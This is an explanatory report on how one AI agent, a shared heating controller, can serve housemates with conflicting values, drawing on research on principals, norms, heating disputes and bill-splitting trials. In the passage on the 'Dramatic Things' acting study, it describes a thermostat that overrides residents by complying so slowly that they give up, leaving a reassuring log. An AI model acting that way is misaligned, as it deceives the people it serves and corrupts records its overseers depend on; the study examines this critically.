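# Multiple-user social dilemmas: one AI agent serving several people with conflicting values, with home heating as the worked case

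## What a multiple-user social dilemma is

A multiple-user social dilemma is a decision that affects several people who cannot all get what they want. They may rank their values differently, a value may conflict with a rule of the place they share, or two of those rules may conflict. Computer scientists use the term mostly for decisions that software makes on people's behalf. The stakes can be low, as when a thermostat sets the temperature of a shared living room.

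Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a heated home and split the energy bill three ways. Ana's chest gets worse in the cold. Ben likes to sit in a T-shirt. Cleo is short of money and would rather put on a jumper than turn up the heating.

| | Would choose | Ranks the values |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23 °C | health, comfort, thrift |
| Ben | 21 °C | comfort, thrift, health |
| Cleo | 16 °C | thrift, health, comfort |

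One controller runs the boiler, and it has to pick one setpoint, the temperature it tries to hold. A setpoint of 21 °C suits Ben, but it is two degrees too cold for Ana, and Cleo has to help pay for five degrees more than Cleo wants. The average of their preferred temperatures, 20 °C, is nobody's choice. Voting on the values themselves does not help either, because the majority preferences form a cycle: two of the three people put health above comfort, two put comfort above thrift, and two put thrift above health.

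### Agents, stakeholders and principals

In this setting, an agent is software that chooses actions on behalf of people. One example is a heating controller that picks the target temperature based on the time of day, the weather forecast and the household's habits. A dial thermostat is not an agent, because it only holds the temperature someone last set.

A stakeholder is anyone whom the agent's action affects, whether or not that person can give it instructions. *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* (2024) uses a similarly broad definition that includes organisations as well as individuals. In Ana's home, the stakeholders would include the friend asleep on the sofa and the landlord, whose walls go mouldy without heating.

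A principal is a stakeholder on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions count, though usage varies. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, define a principal as a stakeholder who is active in the system and can choose actions in it. When a hospital transfers a patient, for example, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient generally is not. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that work for different parties, adds that the agent must be accountable to its principal. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, count Anthropic and the businesses that build on its models as principals alongside the end users. By that usage, if the heating controller in Ana's living room were based on Claude, the firm that sold it would also be a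 principal. Ana, Ben and Cleo are all principals if the controller takes instructions from each of them. It then needs an explicit rule for arbitrating between them, as *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

Many agents avoid the problem by having a primary user, the one person they serve first, usually the account holder. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent exactly one primary user and any number of other stakeholders. This suits a phone, which has a clear owner. In the running example of *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), an agent decides whether to let a phone ring when the noise may annoy people nearby. A boiler has no such obvious owner, and if Ben is its primary user, that may be only because he was at home when the installer came.

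*A Declarative Goal-oriented Framework for Smart Environments with LPaaS* (2021) separates two roles that a single household account tends to merge. Users set goals for the room around them, while a system administrator defines the policy for resolving conflicts between those goals. Ben has the only login, so Ben would hold both roles and write the rule for settling disagreements with Ana and Cleo.

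### Values and norms

A value is something a person holds important in general, such as comfort, health, thrift or privacy. Conflicts over home heating involve more than bodily comfort. *From thermal comfort to conflict* (Sovacool, Martiskainen and colleagues, 2020) collected examples from British homes and found three motives about equally often: wanting to be comfortable oneself, wanting to save money or keep control, and wanting to make others comfortable.

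A value preference is a person's ranking or weighting of values in a given context. Ajmeri and colleagues write it as a pair of ranking and context. Cleo's might be (thrift ≻ comfort, ordinary evening) and (comfort ≻ thrift, grandmother visiting), where ≻ means "ranks above". An agent that learned the first pair and applied it during the grandmother's visit would serve Cleo badly. Simpler models omit context. Woodgate (2023) sketched a smart-heating simulation in *Ethical Principles for Reasoning about Value Preferences* that gave each stakeholder one fixed ranking, and listed changing preferences as future work.

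A norm is a rule of expected behaviour in a shared setting, such as a house agreement or a law. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, Sileno and Zurek (2026) propose modelling compliance with a norm as all-or-nothing and service to a value as a matter of degree. Suppose the three have agreed that the setpoint stays at or below 18 °C after ten at night. At eleven, 18 °C complies with the agreement and 19 °C breaks it. For Ana's health, though, 19 °C is better than 18 °C and worse than 21 °C.

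Norms usually have a value behind them, as the night-time limit exists to save money. But a household's norms may not match the values of the people who now live there. One reason, according to *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020), is that agents copy norms from other agents without copying the values that produced them. If Cleo and two former housemates agreed on the limit years ago, and Ana and Ben went along with it when they moved in, the limit reflects a concern for saving money that two of the three current housemates rank below comfort.

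### The three conflicts

An agent serving one household can face all three situations that Murukannaiah and colleagues list as difficult: one user's value preferences conflict with those of other users, a norm conflicts with a user's value preferences, or norms conflict with each other.

- **Person against person.** At seven in the evening no rule applies. Ana's health calls for 23 °C and Cleo's thrift for 16 °C.
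- **Value against norm.** At eleven the limit of 18 °C applies, and Ana, who is still up, is cold enough to cough.
- **Norm against norm.** The household has also agreed that when someone is ill the room stays at 20 °C or above. Ana comes down with bronchitis, and at ten o'clock the two agreements demand different things.

Sileno and Zurek's notation shows why these are separate problems. Let s be the present situation, A the set of setpoints that the controller could choose, and AR(s) the acceptable region, the part of A that the norms leave open in that situation. Let v(s, a) measure how well setpoint a serves some value. The agent then solves

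a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), for a in AR(s),

which means that it picks the best setpoint among those the norms allow.

A conflict between persons concerns v. The formula takes one function, but the household has at least three, so someone has to decide how to combine them. Procedures for doing so, called aggregation rules, range from taking the average to favouring whoever is worst off. A conflict between a value and a norm concerns the boundary of the acceptable region, not v. The formula still returns an answer, 18 °C, but the setpoint that would serve Ana's health best lies outside that region, so it may be sensible to question the rule. When norms conflict, the formula returns no answer. No setpoint is both at most 18 °C and at least 20 °C, so AR(s) is empty, and a better estimate of anybody's values would not change that. The agent needs a priority between the two agreements, an exception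 to one of them or, if it has neither, a person to ask.

Woodgate adds a case in which values and norms do not conflict, yet the agent must still take a variety of preferences into account fairly. On a mild Sunday with no rule in force, all three might put comfort first, but Ana is comfortable at 23 °C and Ben at 21 °C. This is not a dilemma on a strict reading of the definition, but the controller must still reconcile their preferences, and an agent that looked only for conflicts between values would miss the problem. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2024), in *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, place such decisions under "soft ethics", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for working out what one ought to do over and above the existing norms.

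### Where the term comes from

The idea predates the term "multiple-user social dilemma". In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) complained that research on machine ethics dealt almost entirely with "ethics in the small", the choice one agent makes in a quandary. They proposed studying the whole sociotechnical system, which includes people and organisations, the software that acts for them, and the norms that hold between them. Their example is Jean Valjean, who steals bread in *Les Misérables* to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting the family starve. Chopra and Singh decline to judge Valjean and instead fault the society that left him only those two options.

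They recommend governance, by which they mean a continuing effort among stakeholders to align a system's norms with their values. The stakeholders design norms, check whether people follow them, and revise them based on what happens. For Ana's household, this means that the choice between 19 and 20 °C tonight matters less than whether splitting the bill equally three ways makes sense, who may change the setpoint, and what happens when someone is ill.

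Chopra and Singh take the point rather far. They hold that ethical dilemmas do not yield productive research questions, and they call surveys of people's opinions about them "little more than parlor games". But a heating controller has to choose a setting for the boiler even if the household has not yet reformed its rules. Murukannaiah and colleagues considered both levels, asking how to specify a whole system in light of its stakeholders' value preferences and how a single agent within it should treat the people its actions affect. Their paper listed the three conflicts, which it called "social dilemma situations", as scenarios that a simulation might generate to show stakeholders how a proposed system would behave.

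The full phrase appears in a short paper, *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, May 2022). Its abstract says that dilemmas arise "when values are misjudged or norms conflict". That wording doesn't quite fit the heating case. If a controller mistakes Cleo's thrift for indifference, it has misjudged a value, but better information would correct the mistake and Ana and Cleo would still disagree. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, August 2022) puts differing value preferences at the centre of such dilemmas. Its everyday example is a smart-home agent deciding when to turn on the heating, which it mentions in part of one sentence without specifying temperatures or a household.

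The term is still used, mainly by the same group at the University of Bristol. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeats that such dilemmas come up in everyday settings and observes that earlier research explored cases where one principal's decision affects many others, leaving cases where many affect many for future work. Shared heating seems to be a case of the second kind, since three people tell the controller what they want and all three live with the result.

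### The other social dilemma

Economists and psychologists have long used "social dilemma" in a different sense. CORE Econ, an economics textbook, applies it to situations in which people who each pursue their own ends end up with a worse result than they could have reached by acting together. Its leading example is climate change. In this report, this older kind is called a free-rider dilemma.

Ana, Ben and Cleo can face such a dilemma too. Suppose each has a small electric heater under the desk that warms only its owner's feet. An evening's use is worth €2 to the owner and adds €3 to the bill, which the three split equally. Each person gains €1 by switching on their heater, whatever the others do, but if all three switch on, each pays €3 for €2 of warmth. In a building, the effect grows with the number of flats. A resident of a 28-flat block calculated in *Shared Gas* (2002) that, because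 the households shared the gas bill, gas heating was cheaper for each of them until gas cost 28 times as much as electricity. Field trials would have to establish how far real tenants behave this way.

Using software agents does not remove the problem. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) models agents that each schedule an appliance for a different consumer. Each agent can keep to its owner's preferred start time or choose another at some inconvenience, but given the costs, the overall outcome is not the best possible if they all keep to the preferred time. The conflict there is between agents that each serve one person faithfully, whereas a multiple-user social dilemma can involve just one agent, with the conflict between the people it serves.

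The two kinds also differ in how they can be solved. In the heater case, all three people would be better off if they all left their heaters unplugged, so a binding promise or a separate meter for each desk would solve the problem. Neither would settle the setpoint. If each person prefers temperatures closer to their own choice, any change within the range from 16 to 23 °C makes somebody worse off, so Ana and Cleo would still disagree even if they cooperated fully.

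When both are present, they interfere with each other. Ana asks for 23 °C but pays only a third of what an extra degree costs, and might ask for 22 °C if charged in full. A controller that treats requested temperatures purely as evidence of what people value will therefore count some free-riding as need.

### Why heating is a hard case

With some shared devices, people can divide up what the device provides. *A Declarative Goal-oriented Framework* describes a room in a student flat where Alice wants to watch a film while Bob is still studying. The room has a main light, a bed light and a corner light, and some combination may suit both. But it has only one air-conditioning system, so the software can at best look for a compromise between their preferences. Because air mixes, any change the controller makes for Ana also affects Cleo.

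People also respond differently to the same air. *Smart buildings as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes a system in which software agents represent each user's comfort through Fanger's PMV, or "predicted mean vote", a standard index of how warm or cold people will feel. The system adapts the index to each person, and when several people are present it looks for a compromise and may suggest that some of them change their clothes. This makes sense because clothing is one of the few things affecting warmth that people in the same room can vary individually, but it has limits. At 18 °C, Cleo can put on a jumper, but Ana can't as easily stop the cold from affecting her bad chest. If both report only "too cold", the controller cannot distinguish a preference from a medical need.

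Heating costs also burden people unevenly, and not in proportion to the warmth they get. If the bill is split equally three ways, Cleo's share takes a larger part of Cleo's income than Ben's does of his. If Ben works from home and Cleo is out until eight, Cleo pays a third of the cost of heating the home in the afternoon without being there to benefit. In a different household, the rent might include heating, so the landlord would pay for warmth that only the tenants feel.

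Finally, the people who feel the temperature and the people who can instruct the agent are often different groups. A small child has no login and may not be able to say what is wrong. A guest will usually put up with the cold out of politeness. A tenant whose landlord holds the account may have strong views or a health condition but no access to the controls. Such people are stakeholders but not principals under Murukannaiah and colleagues' definitions: they have an interest in how the system works but no part in its decisions. A controller that weighs only the instructions it receives could be perfectly fair to Ana, Ben and Cleo and still leave the friend on the sofa cold at 16 °C.

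## What interviews and surveys show about heating conflicts at home

Building scientists, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists have all studied how people heat their homes, but they have rarely connected their findings. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) tried to connect them in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) They searched academic databases, finishing in May 2026, for English-language research on home heating that covered both automated or sensor-based systems and the people who use them. They read 316 papers in full, kept 286, and found the other 255 by following up references. They recorded each study's aims, methods and findings and grouped the studies by theme.

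A scoping review of this kind maps what researchers have studied. It doesn't pool their numbers, so it can't tell us how often housemates fall out over the heating. The figure of 541 also needs some care. Many of the studies concern sensors, the physiology of feeling warm, or the efficiency of heating equipment. On disagreements between residents the review leans on a much smaller set, above all on a diary study from Ohio that Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) published as *Thermostat wars?*

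### Personalisation against negotiation

Korus-Du and colleagues identify four tensions that can make a technically sound heating system fail in a real home. One is between what sensors measure and what people feel. A motion detector may register a room as empty when someone is reading quietly in it. Another is between efficiency and health. If Ana, Ben and Cleo heated their home to 16 °C all winter, their low gas bill might look like successful energy saving while Ana's chest got worse. A third is between automation and agency, because a system that saves people from adjusting the heating can give them the new work of setting it up and correcting it.

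The remaining tension, between personalisation and negotiation, matters most for a shared controller. Engineers have developed personal comfort models, which predict how warm or cold a particular person will feel from inputs such as air temperature, clothing and activity. Even with a perfect model of each of the three housemates, the controller would still have only one boiler. It might also misjudge what Cleo wants, because Cleo asks for 16 °C to save money and an accurate model of Cleo's body might well recommend 20 °C. Korus-Du and colleagues argue that even a valid individual preference cannot establish whose preference should govern a shared room. The international standards for thermal comfort describe reference conditions and don't settle that question either.

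Comfort models leave out several aspects of living together. Residents keep different hours. One may be caring for another, so Ben might turn the heating up for Ana while feeling warm himself. If only one person has the app, the system may treat that account holder as the whole household. Residents also share a budget, so they need some understanding about how much heating is worth paying for. According to the review, a rule that looks neutral can spread discomfort unevenly under these conditions. For example, the limit of 18 °C after ten at night applies to all three housemates but is harder on Ana, who has a cough.

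This makes a controller's records hard to interpret. Suppose the log shows that at 21:40 somebody lowered the setpoint from 21 to 18 °C. Ben may have been too hot, Cleo may have been worrying about the bill, or the three may have talked it over and agreed. Korus-Du and colleagues say the same manual override could result from a prediction error, a wish for control, a household compromise, care for a vulnerable resident or a schedule the household can't afford. Because the log records only what changed and when, someone has to ask the residents, preferably all of them, to learn why.

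The review recommends that anyone evaluating a heating system find out who can change the settings, whose feedback reaches the model, whose discomfort goes unnoticed and how the household reaches compromises. It also recommends shared permissions and an explicit way of resolving conflicts. These recommendations are sensible, but they are inferences from the literature, and the review does not show that households with these features get on better. The review notes that few studies combine control logs and temperature measurements with accounts from every affected resident.

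### Who disagrees, and about what

Sovacool and colleagues offer the most detailed catalogue of heating disputes, with 20 examples drawn from diaries, mobile blogging and interviews from 100 homes in Birmingham, Manchester, Newcastle and the Welsh town of Bridgend. They defined social conflict broadly, as opposing goals, aims or values held by different people. The examples covered five kinds of relationship: parents and children, hosts and guests, roommates, landlords and tenants, and couples.

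Ana, Ben and Cleo could be in at least three of these relationships. They are roommates, they become hosts when a friend sleeps on the sofa, and they rent from a landlord. The relationship affects what people can reasonably say. Ben can tell Cleo that 16 °C is ridiculous, but the friend on the sofa probably can't, and a tenant may hesitate to complain to the landlord who decides whether to renew the lease.

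Some of the disputes were minor annoyances over preferences. Others concerned attitudes, and these were more intense because residents took a housemate's or partner's heating habits as evidence that the person was lazy, careless or wasteful. For example, Cleo might come home at eight to find the radiators on full and Ben's window open. Cleo says the setpoint should be 18 °C, but the real complaint is that Ben doesn't think about other people's money. If the controller splits the difference at 19.5 °C, Cleo will still be annoyed, because a compromise on temperature doesn't address that complaint.

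Some judgements also favour heating. Korus-Du and colleagues report that warmth can signify hospitality or care, and that some people avoid extra clothing indoors because they associate it with frailty and old age. Telling Ana to put on a jumper may therefore insult her, even if the jumper is cheap and effective. People can also disagree about what counts as waste. Cleo may think heating an empty hallway wastes money, while Ben considers it normal for any household.

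The wish to make others comfortable, one of the motives that Sovacool and colleagues found, makes it harder for an agent to collect preferences accurately. When Ben asks for 23 °C, Ben may be asking for Ana's sake. If the controller treats this as Ben's own preference and also counts Ana's request for 23 °C, it gives Ana's comfort double weight and leaves out Ben's. To avoid this, it would have to ask Ben separately what temperature Ben would choose if nobody else were home.

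The researchers were building a typology, and a single household could supply several examples or none, so the share of homes with heating conflicts can't be calculated from the 20 examples. The 100 homes were also unusual because they belonged to a "Living Lab" run by the Energy Systems Catapult, a British organisation that tests energy services with consumers. The organisation's *The delight of better control* explains that the project let households control the temperature of each room from a smartphone. That could prevent some quarrels, since people in separate bedrooms can each choose the temperature they sleep in. It could also start new ones, for example when someone changes the living room temperature while away from home.

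### How the disagreements end

In autumn 2017, Sintov and her co-authors had research assistants go door to door in Columbus, Ohio, to recruit adults who lived with at least one other person and had an adjustable thermostat. Every night for two weeks, each participant answered two questions by phone or email, one about whether anybody had adjusted the thermostat that day and one about any discussions of how warm or cool the house was. The final sample covered 112 households and 1,568 household-days, with replies on 1,413 of them.

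Sintov and colleagues sorted the discussions by whether people agreed when they started talking and whether they agreed when they stopped.

| Type of discussion | Agreed at the start | Agreed at the end | Days reported | Thermostat change that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | yes | yes | 55 | more likely |
| Compromise | no | yes | 58 | more likely |
| Conflict | no | no | 31 | less likely |

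Participants reported some kind of discussion on 243 days, about one reply in six, though many of the accounts were too vague to classify. Open conflict came up in only about 2% of replies. On 250 days, participants mentioned that somebody at home felt too hot or too cold, eight times as many days as they reported conflict. Some of those people presumably fixed the problem or reached a compromise, and others may have put on a sweater and kept quiet. The diaries don't show how many did each, but they give good reason for a controller not to assume that people who don't complain are comfortable.

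The last column of the table surprised the researchers, who had expected conflicts to lead to more thermostat changes. Their estimates imply that, after adjusting for discomfort in the household, the odds of a change were about a quarter as high on days with a conflict as on days without one. The odds more than doubled with an agreement or a compromise. An unresolved argument thus tended to leave the temperature where it was, which favors whoever is happier with the current setting. If the setpoint is 18 °C and Ana and Cleo argue without result, Cleo gets close to the temperature Cleo wanted and Ana goes to bed cold.

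Women seemed to end up in that position more often than men. The 60 women in the sample reported feeling too hot or too cold on an average of 0.77 days over the fortnight, compared with 0.21 days for the 52 men. Women were also less likely to report agreements and compromises, and somewhat more likely to report conflicts, though the difference in conflicts fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Sintov and colleagues suggest that others may be more inclined to give in when men press for the temperature they want.

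The data fit that explanation, but they also fit a difference in how men and women describe the same discussion. Ohio State University quotes Sintov as saying that a woman might describe as a conflict what a man would describe as a compromise. Suppose Ana asks for 23 °C and Ben turns the heating up from 20 to 21 °C. Ben might write "compromise" in his diary, while Ana, who is still cold, writes "conflict". Comparing two diaries from the same home would settle the matter, but the researchers tried to recruit pairs and failed. In the eight households where two people did enrol, they tossed a coin to decide which one to drop. They also did not record who started each discussion or whether people turned the heating up or down.

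The sample has another gap that matters for Cleo. Of the participants, 93% had at least a bachelor's degree and 79% had a household income above $100,000. People who paid close attention to their energy bills were no more or less likely to adjust the thermostat. This is only weak evidence that money plays little part in these decisions, because a sample this well off would include few conflicts over a bill that one resident can barely afford.

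These studies therefore don't show how common heating conflicts are in general. The Ohio diaries give a rate for one prosperous group during one autumn. Korus-Du and colleagues likewise decline to treat a qualitative study of 30 Danish households during the 2022 energy crisis as an estimate for Europe. That study found that heating practices varied with residents' energy vulnerability and environmental concern. The interviews and diaries do show that these conflicts occur in ordinary relationships, and that people attach meanings to them that a temperature reading doesn't capture.

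### The person who set it up

When a household argument leaves the setpoint unchanged, it favours whoever chose it. In a home with smart devices, that is often the person who installed them. Korus-Du and colleagues cite *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) on how unequal ownership of an app can divide a household into controlling and passive users. *We Just Use What They Give Us* (Koshy, Park and colleagues, 2021) calls these users "pilots" and "passengers". Koshy, Park and colleagues surveyed people online and found that whoever configures the devices often ends up with more control over them than the rest of the household.

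This can happen without anyone wanting power. Ben was at home when the installer came, so Ben created the account, named the rooms and entered a schedule that suited Ben's working day. Ben then learned how the app worked, and Ana and Cleo found it easier to ask Ben for a change than to make one themselves. Their requests now go through Ben, who has a preference too. One participant in *Control in Context* (2026), a qualitative study of how people manage smart homes, described a stronger version, in which their wife could not change a routine that the participant had added in one app. Manufacturers set account permissions like these through the product's design and can change them.

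A survey that asks only about conflicts tends to miss this sort of influence. Ana and Cleo may never have argued with Ben about the schedule because they never thought of it as anyone's decision. An agent that learns from past settings would then learn Ben's habits and treat them as the household's.

### Acting out a quarrel with a thermostat

Interviews can only cover devices that people already have. Cila, Lupetti and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic Things*, wanted to know what it would be like to live with products that stand up for values of their own, so they hired four professional actors. In one session of about eight hours, the actors improvised scenes in which some played smart products and one played the resident. Their props included a real smart thermostat valve, and the researchers discussed each scene with them afterwards.

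In one scene, the resident came home chilled and wanted a warmer living room, but the thermostat kept the temperature below 20 °C to save energy. The resident also wanted a third cup of coffee from a machine programmed to allow two a day. The actor playing the resident became very upset when the coffee machine refused, and later said that the refusal itself hurt less than having no chance to negotiate or to explain that the day was exceptional because it was snowing in April.

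The actors resented devices that would not bargain, but in other scenes they also resented having to bargain all the time. In one, the resident moved a plant twice and bargained with a security camera over how far to open the curtains. The solution satisfied everyone except the resident, who complained that it no longer felt like home. The same actor described the arrangement as "working for the devices". Cila and colleagues conclude that products should explain which values they are serving and why, and should respond to exceptional circumstances.

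The actors also invented ways for a thermostat to override residents without openly refusing their requests. One was to comply so slowly that the resident would eventually give up and return the setting to 19 °C. The controller's log would look reassuring, because it would show a request, an attempt to meet it, and then a resident who had apparently changed their mind.

Four people improvising for a day can show what a situation might feel like, but the session is limited evidence about households. The researchers acknowledge that human performers made the products seem more open to persuasion than real ones. They also chose to leave out conflicts between users, partly because these are hard to resolve automatically, so every scene was a conflict between one resident and one or more devices, or between devices. If Ana wanted 23 °C and the controller kept the temperature lower to limit Cleo's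 costs, Ana might be less angry than the actor was, knowing that a friend's budget was at stake, or might be angrier, both with Cleo and with the controller.

### What an agent would take away

If the controller could choose a tolerable setpoint every evening without Ana, Ben or Cleo having to discuss it, they would save time and probably avoid some bad tempers. But there are reasons to think they would also lose something.

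People learn about each other's reasons by arguing. Until they talk, Cleo may assume that Ana just likes a warm room, and Ana may not know that Cleo is behind on the rent. Cila and colleagues point out that people can negotiate what a value means as well as an outcome, whereas a proposed system of negotiating software agents treated values as static. After talking, they might agree that thrift means turning off the radiators in empty rooms, and Cleo might stop objecting to 21 °C in the living room. Even if an agent combined the three original rankings fairly, it would be using rankings that a conversation could have changed.

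If Cleo agrees to a warmer room because Ana is ill, Ana has something to be grateful for and may return the favour. If the controller imposes the same temperature, Cleo's bill is just as high, but Cleo hasn't done Ana a favour. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study that began with 13 interviews in shared American homes, counts an event as an interpersonal conflict if it weakens a relationship and as an interpersonal benefit if it strengthens one. By that standard, a disagreement over the heating that ends in a favour might be a benefit, and an agent designed to minimise disagreements would remove it.

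Cila and colleagues cite earlier research in which home automation threatened similar goods. For example, lights that switch themselves off give parents fewer chances to teach children not to be wasteful. Automated heating could plausibly have the same effect, though the example is about lighting.

Automation may also interfere with house rules. Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues (2023), in *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy*, followed six families in a small British city for at least six months as they installed and used smart devices. They found that the families used roles and rules to account for what they did, rather than to create order in the home. Under the night-time limit in Ana's household, turning the heating up at eleven can mean that Ana has to give the others an explanation, and "I can't stop coughing" is a good one. Software that locks the setpoint at 18 °C enforces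 the limit more strictly than the housemates intended, because it allows no exceptions for good reasons.

Kraemer and colleagues also report earlier field research in which households controlled access to devices through social understandings rather than technical restrictions. They argue that designers should learn from homes that manage this well. But they were studying privacy, and they chose families because they wanted to study healthy relationships, so their findings may not apply to three renters who met through an advertisement. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, found that smart-home platforms served multiple users poorly even in homes where people got on well.

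The case against preserving negotiation is that some people regularly lose. The Ohio diaries suggest that people who were uncomfortable most often were also less likely to report an agreement. Small children and polite guests barely take part. Having to ask for heat every night is humiliating when housemates treat the request as a sign of laziness. Ana might much prefer to tell the controller about the bad chest once, in private, and never have to defend it to Ben and Cleo again. Sintov and colleagues themselves propose that a heating system could mediate, with each resident entering a preferred temperature and current level of comfort. When they wrote, the evidence for such systems consisted of simulations and demonstrations with fewer than ten people.

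Whether an agent could replace household negotiation depends largely on whether people value the negotiation itself or only the feeling of having a say. Korus-Du and colleagues cite evidence that perceived control can make people more accepting of a temperature even before it changes. An agent could give residents a say by taking requests from everyone, explaining its decisions and allowing objections, but it couldn't replace any value they find in persuading each other and giving way to each other. A trial could distinguish these possibilities by giving comparable households the same range of temperatures, letting some settle the setpoint by talking and others through an agent, and then asking every resident about comfort, fairness and how they get along. None of the interview, diary and acting studies described here made that comparison, so they don't show whether an agent would settle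 these conflicts better than the residents do.

For now, it seems reasonable for the controller to handle routine heating and for the household to decide whether to change what they agreed. Cila and colleagues argued that smart systems need to distinguish routine adjustments from one-off exceptions. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the controller could hold the agreed temperature on ordinary evenings without asking anyone. If Ana overrode the night-time limit three times in a week, it could ask her permission to raise the matter with Ben and Cleo, then let the three of them decide whether 18 °C still made sense.

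## Field trials of shared bills, smart thermostats and temperature voting

Interviews and diaries can show why people disagree about heating, while field trials can test whether people behave differently when their billing, their thermostat or their say in the setpoint changes. The bill and thermostat trials described here took place in homes, but most voting trials took place in offices.

### Splitting the bill three ways

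Suppose that keeping the living room one degree warmer adds €12 a month to the bill, which Ana, Ben and Cleo split equally. Going from 22 to 23 °C is worth €8 a month to Ana and nothing to the other two. Ana asks for the extra degree because her share is only €4, so the household spends €12 on something worth €8. If she had to pay the full €12, she would stop at 22 °C.

Mayr and Souza (2025), in *The Tragedy of the Common Heating Bill*, give a general version of this calculation. They assume that people dislike being away from their ideal temperature, and that the dislike grows with the square of the gap. Rearranged to give a temperature, their result is

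T = T\* − (C / 2κ) × (θ + (1 − θ)/N).

Here T is the temperature a person asks for, T\* is the temperature they would choose if heat were free, and C is the cost of one more degree. κ measures how much the person minds a gap between T and T\*. N is the number of people who share the bill, and θ is the fraction of the bill that depends on each person's own use.

Suppose Ana's T\* is 23.5 °C and κ is €4 per squared degree. If three people split the bill equally, θ is 0 and Ana asks for 23 °C. If Ana alone paid for every extra degree, θ would be 1 and Ana would ask for 22 °C.

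Mayr and Souza wrote their formula for separate flats, where only the household that turns up the heat enjoys it. In a shared room everyone feels the extra degree, so charging Ana the full cost isn't always right either. If the degree were worth €5 to each of the three, its total value would be €15 and its cost €12, so they ought to buy it, but none of them would if they had to pay for it alone. An equal split works well when people value the degree about equally. When they don't, those who value it most ask for too much heat and those who value it least ask for too little. In asking for 23 °C, Ana ignores the two-thirds of the extra cost that the others pay, while Cleo, who asks for 16 °C, ignores how the cold affects Ana.

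### When tenants pay for their own use

Elinder, Escobar and Petré (2017), in *Consequences of a Price Incentive on Free Riding and Electric Energy Consumption*, studied about 1,800 flats owned by a private housing company. In about 800 of them, rent included unlimited electricity until the company installed meters in 2011 and 2012 and began charging tenants for what they used. The tenants of the other 1,000 flats had paid for their own electricity all along. Elinder and colleagues compared daily use in the two groups from 2007 to 2015 and estimated that the change permanently cut electricity use by about 25%.

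Tenants started saving as soon as they heard that they would have to pay for electricity. Almost all the reduction came from households that had previously used a great deal, a minority of about one in five according to Uppsala University's press release, *One in five residents overuses electricity at neighbours' expense*. Most tenants apparently hadn't been taking much advantage of free electricity.

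Electricity bills cover more than heating, so heat meters provide more direct evidence. Mayr and Souza obtained bills for 44,415 flats in 4,124 Swiss buildings from the company that manages the buildings. Households usually paid a fixed share of their building's heating costs, normally based on floor area. Between 2008 and 2022, 185 of the buildings switched to charging each household for its own heat. The researchers compared the change in spending in those buildings with the change over the same years in buildings that had not switched.

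Heating expenses fell by 17% (standard error 1.1 percentage points, 95% confidence interval roughly 15 to 19%). The estimated saving was 144 Swiss francs a year per household (standard error 20). Owners decided which buildings got meters, so this wasn't a randomised trial. They also often renovated at around the same time, and without adjustments for renovations, weather and regional trends, the estimate rises to 21%. But spending in the two groups had followed similar paths before the switch, which makes it more plausible that the meters caused most of the fall.

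The savings were larger in bigger buildings. Flats that had shared a bill with more than 12 neighbours saved about 111 francs a year more than those with up to eight (standard error 45). The formula alone wouldn't predict much of a difference, because a household that splits its bill eight ways already pays only an eighth of the cost of its extra heat, and splitting it sixteen ways doesn't make the heat much cheaper. Small groups seem to restrain people's heating use, and residents of smaller buildings did report getting on better with their neighbours.

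Other evidence in the study also suggests that only a minority of households free-ride. People on shared bills cut their heating by around 0.6% for each 1% increase in the price of fuel, but would hardly have responded if everyone had behaved as the formula assumes. Mayr and Souza conclude that their results fit a population in which about a quarter of households free-ride. The rest may respond to the average price instead of their own extra cost, misunderstand how billing works, or care about the neighbours. In the researchers' survey of 835 households on shared bills, 19% wrongly believed that they paid for their own use.

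A controller that tries to correct for free-riding might assume that every request is inflated by a degree and subtract a degree from each. If only one resident in four free-rides, this would leave the other three too cold, and one of them could easily be someone like Ana. Three housemates are also a much smaller group than a block of flats, so they may need less correction than the Swiss average suggests. We also can't tell from the average which of the three, if any, is taking advantage.

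Mayr and Souza found that individual charging also raised tenant turnover, which the 17% figure does not show. Turnover rose by 0.15 moves per flat (standard error 0.05), and they infer that about one household in seven left because of the charging. Savings were also larger in flats where the tenants changed. The researchers interpret this as free-riders leaving once they had to pay, and they discount those savings in their welfare calculations because people who move out may burn the same fuel somewhere else. However, a tenant with a bad chest who left because they could no longer afford 23 °C would look the same in the billing data as a free-rider who left.

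Meters also cost 86 francs a year per household. They paid for themselves in only 10% of the buildings that adopted them, or in 63% counting the climate damage avoided at $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the living room that Ana, Ben and Cleo share, a meter can't divide the warmth between them.

Comparing households' temperatures may be a gentler way to change behaviour. Kandul, Lang and Lanz (2019), in *Social comparison and energy conservation in a collective action context*, put temperature monitors in people's flats and told some households how their average temperature compared with that of a control group. More than 90% of the participants shared heating costs with the rest of their building, so most of any saving would go to the neighbours. The comparison still lowered indoor temperatures by an average of 0.28 °C, a small change, but one that required no change to billing. However,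 such comparisons don't take need into account. Ana might turn the heating down after learning that 23 °C is unusually warm, even though Ana's reason for wanting it is as good as before.

### Free-riding within one home

A flat's meter still records the whole household's use. Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental externalities and free-riding in the household*, argue that family members free-ride on each other too, because they share one bill and can't easily monitor who uses what. They tested this with water in Livingstone, Zambia, by giving one spouse a reason to save that the other didn't have.

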